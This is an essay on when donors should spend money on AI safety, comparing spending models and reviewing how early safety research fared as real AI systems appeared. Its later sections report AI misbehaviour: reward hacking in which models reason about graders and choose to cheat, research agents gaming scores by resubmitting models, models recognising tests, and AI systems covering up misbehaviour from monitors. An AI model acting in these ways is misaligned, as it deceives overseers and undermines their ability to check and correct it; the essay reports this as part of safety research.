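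Dickens also assumed that donors can turn any amount of money into research instantly. When a commenter asked about labour, he reran the model with people in place of money. He assumed that the field had 1% of the workers it needed, that recruiting and training more would bring a 20% yearly return, and that the median date for AGI was 2050. The best plan was to spend all labour on recruiting and training until 2050, and then put about 30% of each decade's labour into research. This is an extreme form of Ord's advice, and it produces no new safety research in the half of cases where AGI comes before 2050. Those cases are nearly lost in the model anyway, because the field starts with so few workers.

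### Cook and Corlouer's model

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents the most detailed model. In it, a single funder controls all the money meant for AI risk and chooses how much to spend each year on research and on influence. Research includes knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models. Influence is control over how companies develop AGI, through personal contacts or laws. The funder wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well and places no value on money left over.

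With Tristan Cook's best guesses for the main numbers, the three quantities change each year as follows:

change in money = r × M − x − y

change in research = x^0.3 − 0.03 × R

change in influence = c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25 × I

M, R and I are the funder's current stocks of money, research and influence. The funder spends x on research and y on influence, and the rest of the money grows at a rate r, which starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%. The number c is how much influence a dollar buys compared with 2015. Cook put it at 0.6 in 2022 and expected it to fall eventually to 0.02 as more people compete to influence AI companies.

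The exponents 0.3 and 0.2 represent diminishing returns. Doubling a year's spending on research produces only 23% more research, and doubling spending on influence produces only 15% more influence. This is the strongest reason in the model for spreading the money. Leaving aside depreciation and investment growth, the foundation in the earlier square-root example would get about three times as much research from spreading its money over ten years as from spending it all in one. With the research exponent of 0.3, it would get about five times as much.

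Research depreciates by 3% a year and influence by 25%. Research becomes less relevant as AI changes, and a company that listens to the funder may fall behind its rivals. After five years, 86% of the research would still be useful, but only 29% of the influence would remain. A funder would therefore prefer to buy influence shortly before AGI arrives, but by then it may be very expensive. The exponent on influence (I) favors buying it earlier, because people who already have influence find it easier to get more.

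Research and influence combine into preparedness, S, and preparedness determines the chance of success if AGI arrives in a given year:

S = (w × R^0.3 + (1 − w) × I^0.3)^(1/0.3)

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (S − S0)))

The weight w sets the relative importance of research. The exponent 0.3 means that influence can only partly make up for a lack of research. The second equation gives an S-shaped curve, where k sets the steepness and S0 is the level of preparedness that gives an even chance. Extra preparedness helps a great deal in the middle of the curve and little near either end.

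To score a schedule, Cook and Corlouer multiply the chance of success in each year by the probability that AGI arrives that year, and add up the results. They also discount later years by 2% a year to account for other catastrophes that might make the work useless. A computer then searches for the schedule with the highest score, but it isn't guaranteed to find it.

They tried three AGI timelines and three levels of difficulty. If AGI had arrived in 2022, the chance of success would have been 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case. The table shows the best average yearly spending from 2022 to 2030, as a share of capital. The figure in brackets is the improvement over a funder who spends 2% a year on research and 2% on influence.

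| Difficulty | Median AGI date 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | about 25% (38% better) | about 18% (18% better) | about 15% (12% better) |
| Medium | about 30% (39% better) | about 12% (15% better) | about 10% (12% better) |
| Hard | about 35% (12% better) | about 8% (6% better) | about 5–6.5% (2% better) |

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that funders were then spending at most 3%. For example, Open Philanthropy spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021, which they estimated was under 3% of the money it had set aside for AI risk.

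The hard case has both the fastest and the slowest spending because the curve is S-shaped. A funder at the flat bottom needs a lot more preparedness before extra money makes much difference. If AGI is probably decades away, the funder can save until it can afford to reach the steep part, but if its median forecast for AGI is 2030, it has to spend quickly or it won't get there at all. A funder with short timelines should sometimes still save and bet on AGI coming late. This requires, among other things, a very low chance of success soon, a low discount rate and influence that doesn't become much more expensive.

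The gains from better timing are moderate. They are proportional, so a 15% improvement would raise a 20% chance of success to 23%. A funder who spends only each year's investment growth usually does just 5–15% worse than the best schedule. In their original summary, Cook and Corlouer claimed a gain of 15–50% over the community's likely future spending, but they later changed this to 5–35%. In their table, the gains over spending 4% a year start lower, at less than 2%.

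### Emergency spending

The funder may get a clear warning that AGI is about to arrive, which Cook and Corlouer call a fire alarm. Their main results assume that no alarm comes. When they added an alarm and had the funder spend 10% of its money in the last six months, the chance of success rose by 36%. With 20% of the money over a full year, it rose by 56%. With an alarm, the best schedule was to spend faster in the years before it. This surprised them, and they suspected that the alarm worked like having more money at the start.

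One commenter found a mistake in this part of the model. Cook thought that emergency spending on research would be much less productive, and represented this by lowering an exponent from 0.3 to 0.05. But the effect of a smaller exponent depends on the unit of money. For spending of $500 million, the change reduces the yield from 6.5 to 1.4 if the model counts in millions, but raises it from 0.81 to 0.97 if it counts in billions. Cook and Corlouer counted in millions, and Cook replied that the error didn't reverse the intended effect in their results or affect the main ones, which have no emergency spending. The gains of 36% and 56% are still unreliable, because the size of the penalty depends on an arbitrary choice of unit.

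The low exponent also assumes that, just before AGI, doubling the emergency research budget increases output by only about 3.5%. MacAskill expects nearly the opposite once AI workers can do the research. Cook has since described the alarm period as a crude way to represent automated science shortly before AGI, when returns can be higher than in earlier years. A donor who agrees with MacAskill should therefore put higher returns into the model before using its results.

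### Doubts about the inputs

The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook said he thought about each guess for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". Two of the most important inputs are out of date. The middle timeline resembled forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus in October 2022, when the median date for AGI was 2040, and most forecasters now give earlier dates. The funding estimate dates from just before the collapse of FTX.

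Cook estimated that donors connected with effective altruism had $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. He assumed that about $4 billion of the total would go to AI risk. He estimated that the donors' wealth was growing by 20% a year, based on its rise from about $10 billion in 2015. Without Bankman-Fried's fortune, the growth rate would be about 6%.

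Slower growth lowers the best spending rate, though Cook and Corlouer found that it was still higher than the actual rate at the time. Having less money also favours saving, because the funder needs longer to reach the steep part of the curve. In one test, halving the initial money reduced the discounted chance of success from 32% to 22%, a bigger difference than most of the gains from choosing a better schedule.

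The claim that funders spend too slowly also needs a new estimate, because the 2022 calculation doesn't show whether they are still below the best rate. Coefficient Giving expected to spend more than $1 billion in 2026. Spending $1 billion would use 25% of a $4 billion fund, which is within the range for a 2030 median, but only 5% of a $20 billion fund.

The commenter who found the mistake about units thought the approach was largely right for someone who controls the entire AI safety budget. But a donor who controls only part of it has to consider how others will respond, which turns the problem into a game that is much harder to solve. Cook thought treating the community as one funder worked well enough, since its members share a goal.

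Another commenter was torn between welcoming an easy gain and thinking that so much extra spending would clearly be a terrible idea. The commenter suspected that lavish spending could damage the movement's reputation, or that funders had already paid for every project that looked worthwhile. Either would lower the best spending rate in the short term. In the model, each extra dollar does less good than the last but never does harm. Cook and Corlouer accept that returns may improve as funders start new projects and hire people to assess them, which their fixed exponents don't allow for.

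The model's biggest acknowledged weakness is that it leaves out research that other people pay for. If universities and companies will do a lot of this research anyway, the funder's schedule matters less. The model also leaves out any effect the spending has on when AGI arrives, and any help that better AI systems give to safety researchers.

Cook later reran the model with ranges instead of single guesses for nearly all the inputs. The best fixed rate was then 4–6% of capital a year. If the funder could change the rate in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year until then and 6% afterwards. These rates are far below 35%, partly because a funder who commits to a fixed rate has to keep some money in case AGI comes late. The calculation used few samples and allowed for emergency spending, and Cook thought the rates would be higher without that allowance. Still, the result suggests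 that the highest rates in the original range depend on the funder being fairly sure that AGI will come soon.

Cook and Corlouer also built a second model, in which the community's resources include skills and trust as well as money. The community can let these resources grow, or use them up on work that helps at once but soon goes out of date, such as adding safety features to current systems. The model recommends that the community at first use up no more than about 3% a year if the median forecast for AGI is 2040 or 2050, and 5–10% if it is 2030. This supports Ord's advice to build general resources first. However, the heaviest use comes after the single most likely date for AGI, and a commenter wondered whether this strange result counted against the whole model. The result follows from the assumption that the community's resources grow by 20–40% a year, which makes it tempting to wait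 another year nearly every time.

### What better knowledge of timelines is worth

The best spending rate depends so heavily on timelines that a large funder might pay to learn more about them. Cook extended the model to estimate how much this knowledge is worth. He found the best spending schedule for a forecast with a median of 2027 and for one with a median of 2039, then calculated how much a funder loses by following the schedule for one forecast when the other is right.

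At medium difficulty, a funder who is nearly certain of the later date and then becomes convinced of the earlier one gains 35–40% by changing its spending schedule. A funder who changes its mind the other way gains about 20%. But if success is hard, the funder who was wrongly confident of the early date gains the most, perhaps because it would otherwise have spent too much before the money could grow.

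A funder gains almost nothing from changing its probability for the early forecast by less than ten percentage points, and even a move from 40% to 60% hardly changes the best schedule. Research on timelines is therefore most useful to people who are very confident and might be wrong, and less useful to a funder who already takes both possibilities seriously.

Cook added that the community was spending less than even the later forecast justified. A donor who believed this could favour more spending without first settling on a timeline. The forecasts are now out of date, since the earlier median is only months away, but the reasoning applies to any pair of dates. A funder can work out its best spending schedule under each date and compare the two to see whether better knowledge of timelines is worth paying for.

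### A rule for an uncertain deadline

Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, proposes a much simpler approach. He had money in a donor-advised fund and wanted to know how much of it to give each year. He assumes that money will be useless after the singularity, his term for the point at which AI transforms the world. Giving early can have compounding effects, while waiting can let him use better information. Since he doesn't know which matters more, he would like to give the same amount every year until the singularity.

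Suppose a donor wants to spread his money evenly over the years before the singularity. If he knew it was five years away, he would give 20% of the starting sum each year. If it was ten years away, he would give 10%. When the two are equally likely, he puts half the money toward each plan. He then gives 15% of the starting sum in each of the first five years, 10% from one half and 5% from the other. If the singularity hasn't happened by then, he gives 5% a year for the next five years.

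The same method works for any number of possible dates. For each date that hasn't passed, the donor divides its probability by the number of years from the start to that date, then adds up the results to get this year's share. Dickens tried two distributions with a median of seven years, a log-normal one and a Pareto one, which gives more weight to very late dates. Under both, yearly giving starts at around 20% of the original sum and then declines. The starting share is higher than the 14% a year from an even division over seven years because the early dates require large yearly gifts, which raise the average.

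Dickens advises donors to recalculate before each gift, because it is informative that the singularity hasn't happened yet. In the example with two dates, a donor who recalculates each year with her remaining money gives 15% of the original sum in the first year and 21% in the fifth. By then she has given 85% of the total, compared with 75% under the original plan, and has 3% a year left for the second five years. She gives more in the first five years because each year she again divides the money reserved for the later date between both dates.

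The rule leaves out investment returns. Dickens expects about 5% a year after inflation and says this would make little difference. If the donor still wants to give equal amounts, the first gift in the example rises from 15% to about 17%. A commenter thought it reasonable to expect 50–100% a year from funds that specialise in AI, but Dickens disputed this. With a return of 58% a year, the first gift would rise to 39%, because the remaining money would grow fast enough to fund equal gifts later. But a donor who expects such returns has an obvious reason to give less now and more later. The rule can't account for this because it assumes equal giving rather than showing that it is best.

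Dickens also leaves out other donors. One commenter said their own giving depended heavily on expecting others to give more as they became richer and more worried about AI. If total funding is about to rise, a donor would do more to even out the field's funding by giving more now than by giving equal amounts over time. Dickens also leaves out a gradual takeoff, in which money loses its usefulness over several years.

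### Why the answers differ

| Model | What it maximises | When AGI arrives | Recommended spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now or in a century | Wellbeing over the whole future | No separate date for AGI | Nothing for 100 years, if the interest rate is above the yearly risk |
| By the decade | Welfare from money left after AGI | Median 2050, or ten years away | At most 3% of capital a year, or 5% |
| Research and influence | Chance that AGI goes well | Median 2030, 2040 or 2050 | 25–35%, 8–18% or 5–15% of capital a year until 2030 |
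| Research and influence, uncertain inputs | Chance that AGI goes well | A range of timelines | 4–6% of capital a year, or about 8% until 2030 and then 6% |
| Equal yearly gifts | Nothing; it assumes equal gifts are best | Median seven years away | About 20% of the starting sum in the first year, then less |

Timelines explain only part of the difference in recommended spending rates. Dickens's decade model gives a rate of 5% when the median date for AGI is ten years away, while his later rule starts at about 20% when it is seven years away, and three years can't account for a fourfold difference. Dickens also assumes in the decade model that money left when AGI arrives is still valuable, but treats it as worthless in the later rule. Cook and Corlouer also treat leftover money as worthless, and their best rate is 25–35% with a median eight years away. A donor choosing between 5% and 25% should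 therefore first decide what she thinks her money could do after AGI.

The percentages also have different bases. In Dickens's example, the funder spends 15% of the starting sum each year, and by the fifth year that is 37.5% of what remains. Cook and Corlouer's rates apply to the funder's current capital, including investment growth.

None of these models includes a second group of donors who are about to become rich. The closest is a version of the two-date model in which other people spend money a century from now, which makes giving now look much better. Manifund's reply to MacAskill goes to the other extreme by treating a donor's impact as her share of all philanthropic funding. A donor who expects a large rise in other people's giving should probably spend faster than the single-funder models recommend.

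These rates apply to the field's money as a whole, which gives an individual donor another reason not to copy them. Suppose the field has $4 billion and should spend 12% of it this year ($480 million), but is going to spend only 3% ($120 million). A donor with another $40 million does better to give all of it than to give 12% ($4.8 million), because even with all her money the field would spend only a third of the best amount. If the field were spending far too much, she should save everything instead. Spreading money over time is mainly a policy for donors who are large enough to change the value of the next dollar, or who learn from each round of grants.

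Cook himself advises small donors not to save. In *My recommendations for small donors*, he suggests that they enter a donor lottery, in which many people pool their money and one of them, picked at random, decides where it all goes. Only the winner then needs to spend time deciding when to give. He also suggests that small donors give alongside a large funder they trust, or take a lower salary if they work for an organisation they think is effective.

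Giving alongside a large funder can be less useful if the funder is saving most of its money. When a small donor supports a charity the funder would have supported anyway, the funder may keep the money this frees up and not spend it before AGI arrives. Cook made a rough estimate of this effect for global health in *Calculating how much small donors funge with money that will...*. Under the Metaculus AGI timelines of the time, a gift to a charity above Open Philanthropy's standard was worth about 55% of what the donor would have thought. With a median AGI arrival date of 2030, it was worth about 35%. Cook thought the real effect was probably smaller. The same reasoning applies to AI risk research, where a small donor can avoid the loss by choosing projects that large funders won't fund.

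## Has safety research become easier as AI systems appeared?

In his case for waiting, Hanson predicts that safety research will get much easier once real AI systems exist. Cook and Corlouer leave this effect out of their model, although it could outweigh their reasons for spending early if it is large enough. People had worked on AI safety for well over a decade before large language models appeared, so a donor can compare what became of that early work with what researchers can do now.

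### Research on agents nobody had built

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, did some of the earliest AI safety research. From 2013 it concentrated on Agent Foundations, mathematical work on how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions. One problem is how to make an AI system corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off. This is hard to guarantee in a system that pursues a goal, because the system is usually more likely to reach its goal if it stays on.

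Researchers and policymakers still use the concepts of "corrigibility" and "alignment". Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* traces the wide use of both terms to MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It also reports the criticism that few members of either group had a background in technical AI research, so some of their ideas might not apply to concrete systems.

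MIRI (2024) reports expenses of between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, or roughly $29–36 million over the five years. This covered all of the institute's work, so only part of it went to Agent Foundations.

MIRI's judgement of its own research is mostly negative. In 2017 it moved its main effort to a new programme with more engineering, which Nate Soares wrote in December 2020 had "largely failed", according to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. In 2024 it also closed its Agent Foundations team, according to *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024), a post by a researcher who lost his job. MIRI did this because it thought that alignment research everywhere had gone too slowly to prevent a disaster and that persuading governments to stop AI development had a better chance, not because it had concluded that the team's work was bad. A MIRI employee,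 giving a personal opinion under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, still calls Agent Foundations a "slam dunk" for its time, and thinks that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 was the right bet even though it produced essentially nothing.

Hanson warned that early researchers would guess wrong about the design of future systems, and to some extent they did. Another commenter under the fundraiser quotes a book review by Clara Collier, which points out that Yudkowsky doubted for years that neural networks had much potential. The MIRI employee replied that this never mattered to the argument, since any system powerful enough to do what people want would be very hard to make safe. But a fix can depend on a system's design even if the danger doesn't. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* recalls that in mid-2022 most people in the field had not started thinking about how to align language models in particular.

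### Learning from human feedback

Paul Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017 and worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare two outputs from an AI system and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the system to produce outputs that the second model rates highly. OpenAI, then a nonprofit, employed the researchers, so the project's cost is hard to separate from the rest of OpenAI's budget.

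Christiano saw the method as a first step. He expected that people would eventually be unable to judge the work of very capable AI systems, and he wanted to study ways to help people judge it. But most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to doubted that anyone could train AI on expensive human judgements, so he first had to show that this was practical.

His work went slowly because the available systems were weak. In mid-2017 he and a colleague tried the method on an older type of language model, and the results weren't promising enough to continue. He had hoped to finish a language-model project in the first half of 2018, but the team completed it in 2019. Once language models improved, the method worked well on them, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT.

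This looks like a clear success for early research, and Christiano still thinks the work was worth doing. But he is sure somebody would have developed the method sooner or later. In a comment under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he says the most compelling argument against the work's impact is that most of the follow-up research didn't work well with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. If researchers had to wait for better models anyway, a donor could have waited to fund that part of the work.

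Like Hanson, Christiano believes that the great majority of effective safety work will happen when researchers have systems much closer to posing a risk. But he defends the early work because it uncovers the next problem, since nobody can study how human feedback fails until somebody has made it work. Because this learning depends on someone doing the work, a donor who waits for others to do it may wait a long time.

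Early research can also make dangerous AI arrive sooner. A commenter estimated that ChatGPT had sped up AI as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, and attributed most of ChatGPT's success to training on human feedback. Christiano replied that this method was only a modest improvement on simpler kinds of training, and guessed that his work at OpenAI had sped up the arrival of powerful AI by a few days. If the commenter is right, the research left less time to solve the remaining problems, which lowers q in the break-even rule for any donor who is still saving.

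### The problems researchers listed in 2016

In 2016, six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of five problems that they expected to matter as AI improved. The paper mostly proposed research for other people to do, so it must have cost very little. One of the five problems is reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot that gets a reward whenever it sees no mess could switch off its camera.

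Reward hacking is now a common fault in language models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026), written for MIRI, explains that developers train models on measures that only roughly match what people want. For instance, they reward a model when its program passes a set of tests, but a program can pass without working properly.

So the 2016 list named a real problem well before it became important, but researchers couldn't have studied its present form then because no system was capable of it. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes how earlier systems found simple hacks by accident, whereas recent models often reason about how developers will score them and then choose to cheat.

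Christiano worked on human feedback the following year under his co-author Dario Amodei. Their project addressed one of the problems on the list, how to supervise AI when people can check only a little of its work. Chris Olah, another co-author, later drew a scale of how hard alignment might be. It runs from making a steam engine safe, through the Apollo programme, to solving one of the great open problems in mathematics. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, by an Anthropic researcher, puts faults that people can easily detect, including today's reward hacking, at the steam-engine end, but says the whole problem could still be as hard as Apollo.

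Interpretability research has also produced probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity. In 80,000 Hours' *It's Crunch Time* (2026), host Rob Wiblin says developers now commonly use them to spot and stop dangerous conversations. He thinks probes may be one of the field's most useful results so far.

### The people who stayed

A donor who paid for early research also paid for people to gain experience. When Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, Jan Leike took over his team. Leike has since moved to Anthropic and worked on the experiment in automated safety research described below. Geoffrey Irving led OpenAI's first large project on human feedback for language models, and in 2026 he helped write a warning about the limits of automating safety research. Amodei now runs Anthropic, where much of this research takes place.

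MIRI's influence has also come partly through people. Its ideas contributed to *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that made the dangers of advanced AI much better known. MIRI also helped set up an office for other groups, including Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. The field now has far more people than when MIRI began. Gleave (2025) reports in *AI in 2025* that over 300 people attended an alignment workshop in December 2025.

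This supports Ord's advice to fund the growth of a field before detailed research. But it isn't clear how much of the growth early donors caused, since ChatGPT would have drawn people to the subject anyway. Some of the influence may also have done harm. Campos and Schiff recount that Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, MIRI's main donor at the time. Thiel became the first investor in DeepMind, which set out to build AGI.

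### What researchers can do with real systems

Researchers can deliberately create a fault in a language model and then check whether their methods detect it. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on invented documents about AI systems that try to please their automatic grader. They then trained it to show some of the habits in the documents, and it picked up the rest. Researchers call a model like this a model organism, after the mice and flies that biologists use to study disease. The experiment needs a system that can adopt a character from a written description, which no system could do when MIRI started Agent Foundations.

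AI systems can also do some of the research. In March 2026, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton) introduced an agent that reduces faults such as flattery and political bias in language models with very little human help. The following month, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* announced a larger experiment on how a weak AI model can train a stronger one. This matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than they are.

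In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents propose ideas for training a strong model on a weaker model's answers, run experiments and build on the results. The website Intelligibberish (2026) reports that nine agents worked for five days at a total cost of $18,000. They closed 97% of the gap between training on the weak model's answers and training on correct ones, whereas two human researchers closed 23% in seven days. If a model scored 60% after training on the weak answers and 80% after training on correct ones, closing 97% of the gap would raise its score to about 79%, and closing 23% would raise it to about 65%.

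Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, extended this approach to ten faults, including deception, flattery, reward hacking and invented facts. For each fault, they chose a small AI model to repair and gave the task to a team of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a way to train the model and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, a chip used for AI. The agents could see each other's scores and methods, and kept trying new ideas for up to 48 hours.

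Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the possible improvement it achieved on three to five tests. A method that raised a model's result on a test from 60% to 80%, for example, achieved half of the possible improvement. They combined the tests with a geometric mean, which is zero if any one of them shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't get a high score by doing well on a single test. They also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

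The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. The top-scoring method for each fault also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and most also appeared when another AI system questioned the models over several turns to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 human researchers $150 an hour to propose methods. All had published on at least one of the ten faults, and they had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each spent up to eight hours, and together they produced 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so running five for 6.4 hours would cost roughly $130, not counting the GPUs.

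Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers had to submit an idea without trying it, while the agents could test about 150 methods for each fault and keep the best. With that many attempts, some of the agents' winning margin is probably luck. Researchers at the leading companies might also have done better than the human researchers here, since they have more time and resources.

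The agents still relied on what people had learned. For flattery, 98% of their methods built on an approach that human researchers published in 2023. For power seeking, 95% trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, a technique that descends from Christiano's early work. When Chen and colleagues took away the survey of earlier research in a run on flattery, the improvement fell from 29% to 21% of what was possible. The size of this effect is uncertain because they did only one such run. But giving the agents one of the new human ideas to start from made no difference to their results. So AI researchers may do fine without a person to direct them, as long as people have already done enough research for them to build on.

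In another test, Chen and colleagues had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The best attempt used only about 2,400 training examples. This doesn't mean Anthropic could have skipped its usual alignment training, because the score covers only the ten faults in the study and the early version had already received some alignment training. Anthropic also notes that nobody tested whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

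### Where AI researchers still fail

In each of these experiments, the agents had a score to improve. Much of the research that Dai and MIRI care about has no such score, because people don't yet know how to recognise a correct answer.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions of this more open kind. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, which the agents couldn't look up. One paper was about the personalities that language models take on, and the other about detecting when a model's new data no longer resemble its training data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models and a separate budget for GPUs. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would submissions to a leading conference.

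Both of the agents' papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Kirgis's team had asked colleagues for predictions, and nine of the 11 who answered expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. Instead, the agents did all of the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed servers. But they had poor judgement. One planned to explore different approaches for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

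The agents had plenty of warning that their papers were weak, because each could ask a separate AI reviewer to assess its draft, and the reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same problems.

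Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some. Still, Claude Opus 4.8 beat experienced researchers when it had a score to improve and failed when it had to judge for itself whether it was making progress. A donor who saves money to buy AI labour, as MacAskill suggests, could already buy a lot of research that has a score to improve. For research without one, she would also have to pay experts to check the results, and the reviewers in this test had spent months on the same questions.

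Without such experts, nobody may notice that the research is wrong. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that this could happen even if the AI systems doing the research aren't trying to sabotage it. Many tasks in alignment research are hard to check, so AI systems could repeatedly make the same kind of mistake while people and other AI systems miss it. Developers would then believe that their next system was safe when it wasn't. This would be worse than finding no solution, because then they would at least know they had failed.

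Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts (2.4%) and excluded those attempts. In most cases, an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. They note that the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, so a low rate of cheating now doesn't show that a more determined AI researcher would be as easy to catch. They first announced the results under the title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but later limited the claim in the paper's title to "well-characterized" failures.

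### How better systems make research harder

A test shows whether a model behaves well only if the model acts as it would at any other time. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* mentions signs that models are getting better at recognising tests. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents they were being evaluated, partly because hiding a test from a capable model is increasingly impractical. If a donor waits, researchers will have more capable models to study but may learn less from watching how they behave.

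Researchers also monitor models by reading the reasoning the models write before they answer. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that this reasoning had become harder to monitor in its new model, GPT-6 Astra. A few weeks later, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that developers should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their most important security systems.

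Research that depends on readable reasoning may therefore have its own deadline. If there is a 20% chance each year that models' written reasoning stops being useful, the chance that it can still be studied after five years is only 33%. The earlier example assumed 5% interest and a 60% chance that money can still help. If the two chances are independent, a dollar spent on this study in five years would have to do about four times as much good as a dollar spent now to justify waiting.

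Experiments may also become slower. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study could test many ideas because each test took about half an hour on one GPU. But some faults may appear only after an AI system has worked on its own for days. If a fault takes two days to appear, each test takes nearly 100 times as long. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than AI's other abilities, which are easier to measure. They also point out that researchers can't use agents this way to fix a fault that nobody has made a test for, and a new system may have faults that earlier ones didn't.

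Researchers have so far learned less from better systems about the greatest dangers than about ordinary faults. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* gives one researcher's estimates, from the beginning of 2024, of the chance of catastrophe from three ways a model could become seriously misaligned. These were 5–10% from the basic training on text, 10–15% from later training that accidentally selects a harmful personality, and 20–25% from training on long tasks in the real world. Nearly two years later, the first estimate had fallen to 1–5%. Models had shown some harmful personalities, but only ones that people could easily detect. The danger from long tasks had hardly come up, because developers had done little of that training. The evidence had therefore mostly ruled out the danger that seemed least likely, while researchers had learned little about the one that seemed most likely.

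The researcher proposes starting work on the harder problems now, using model organisms. AI systems should eventually do most of this research, but people will need to know what to ask for and how to tell whether the answer is good. There may not be enough time to do everything at the end.

### How far the record supports waiting

Hanson was right that researchers would find it much easier to fix faults in real systems than in imagined ones. For measurable faults, an hour of an AI researcher's time now costs about $4 instead of $150. A donor can already buy this labour, so to decide whether to wait another five years, she needs to know how much of the remaining research will become cheaper in that time.

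Suppose part of today's safety research becomes 37.5 times cheaper over the next five years and the rest still costs the same. If the donor needs both kinds to make progress, the research that doesn't get cheaper limits how much she gains.

| Share of research that becomes 37.5 times cheaper | Total cost compared with now | Good done by a later dollar (g) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 51% | 1.9 |
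| 80% | 22% | 4.5 |
| 95% | 8% | 13 |

Leaving aside what other donors do, waiting is better in the earlier break-even example if g exceeds about 1.31. That requires more than about a quarter of the research to become this much cheaper, which seems quite possible given how much changed between 2016 and 2026. But g reaches 10 or more only if almost all of the research becomes cheaper, including the work that needs good judgement. The results from Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI systems weren't close to this in the summer of 2026, though they may improve quickly.

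The answer also depends on what the donor wants to fund. She can reasonably wait to fund work on faults that already have good tests, because AI companies have their own reasons to fix them and the work is getting cheaper. Based on the record, she has much less reason to delay funding new tests, research on models whose reasoning people can still read, or training for people to judge what AI researchers produce. AI researchers will need all of these before they can do reliable work on the harder problems.

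We can't know what would have happened without the early funding. OpenAI or another company would probably have discovered learning from human feedback anyway, as Christiano believes, but perhaps with fewer employees who worried about its limits. Somebody else might have come up with MIRI's concepts too. A donor who invested $1 million at 5% in 2013 would have had about $1.6 million in 2023, when researchers had much better systems to study. But many of the experienced researchers she could then have funded had learned their trade with money that other people donated during those ten years.

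## Investment returns, AI timelines and the use of money after AGI

The last example assumed that a patient donor earns 5% a year. Some people expect ten times that return from AI investments. If they are right, waiting could be better even if research never gets easier. But fast progress in AI would leave less time to use the money, so the value of the return depends on when AGI arrives and what money can do afterwards.

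### What one AI fund has earned

The hedge fund Situational Awareness has one of the best-known records in AI investing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, founded it in 2024 to buy shares in companies that would gain from AI, such as chip makers and power suppliers. In the first half of 2025 the fund returned 47% after fees, compared with 6% for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, according to PYMNTS's *Ex-OpenAI Prodigy Turns $1.5B Hedge Fund Into AI Bet* (2025).

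The fund then gained 439% in the first half of 2026 and lost 65% in the third quarter, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026). $100 invested at the start of 2026 was worth $539 at the end of June and about $189 at the end of September.

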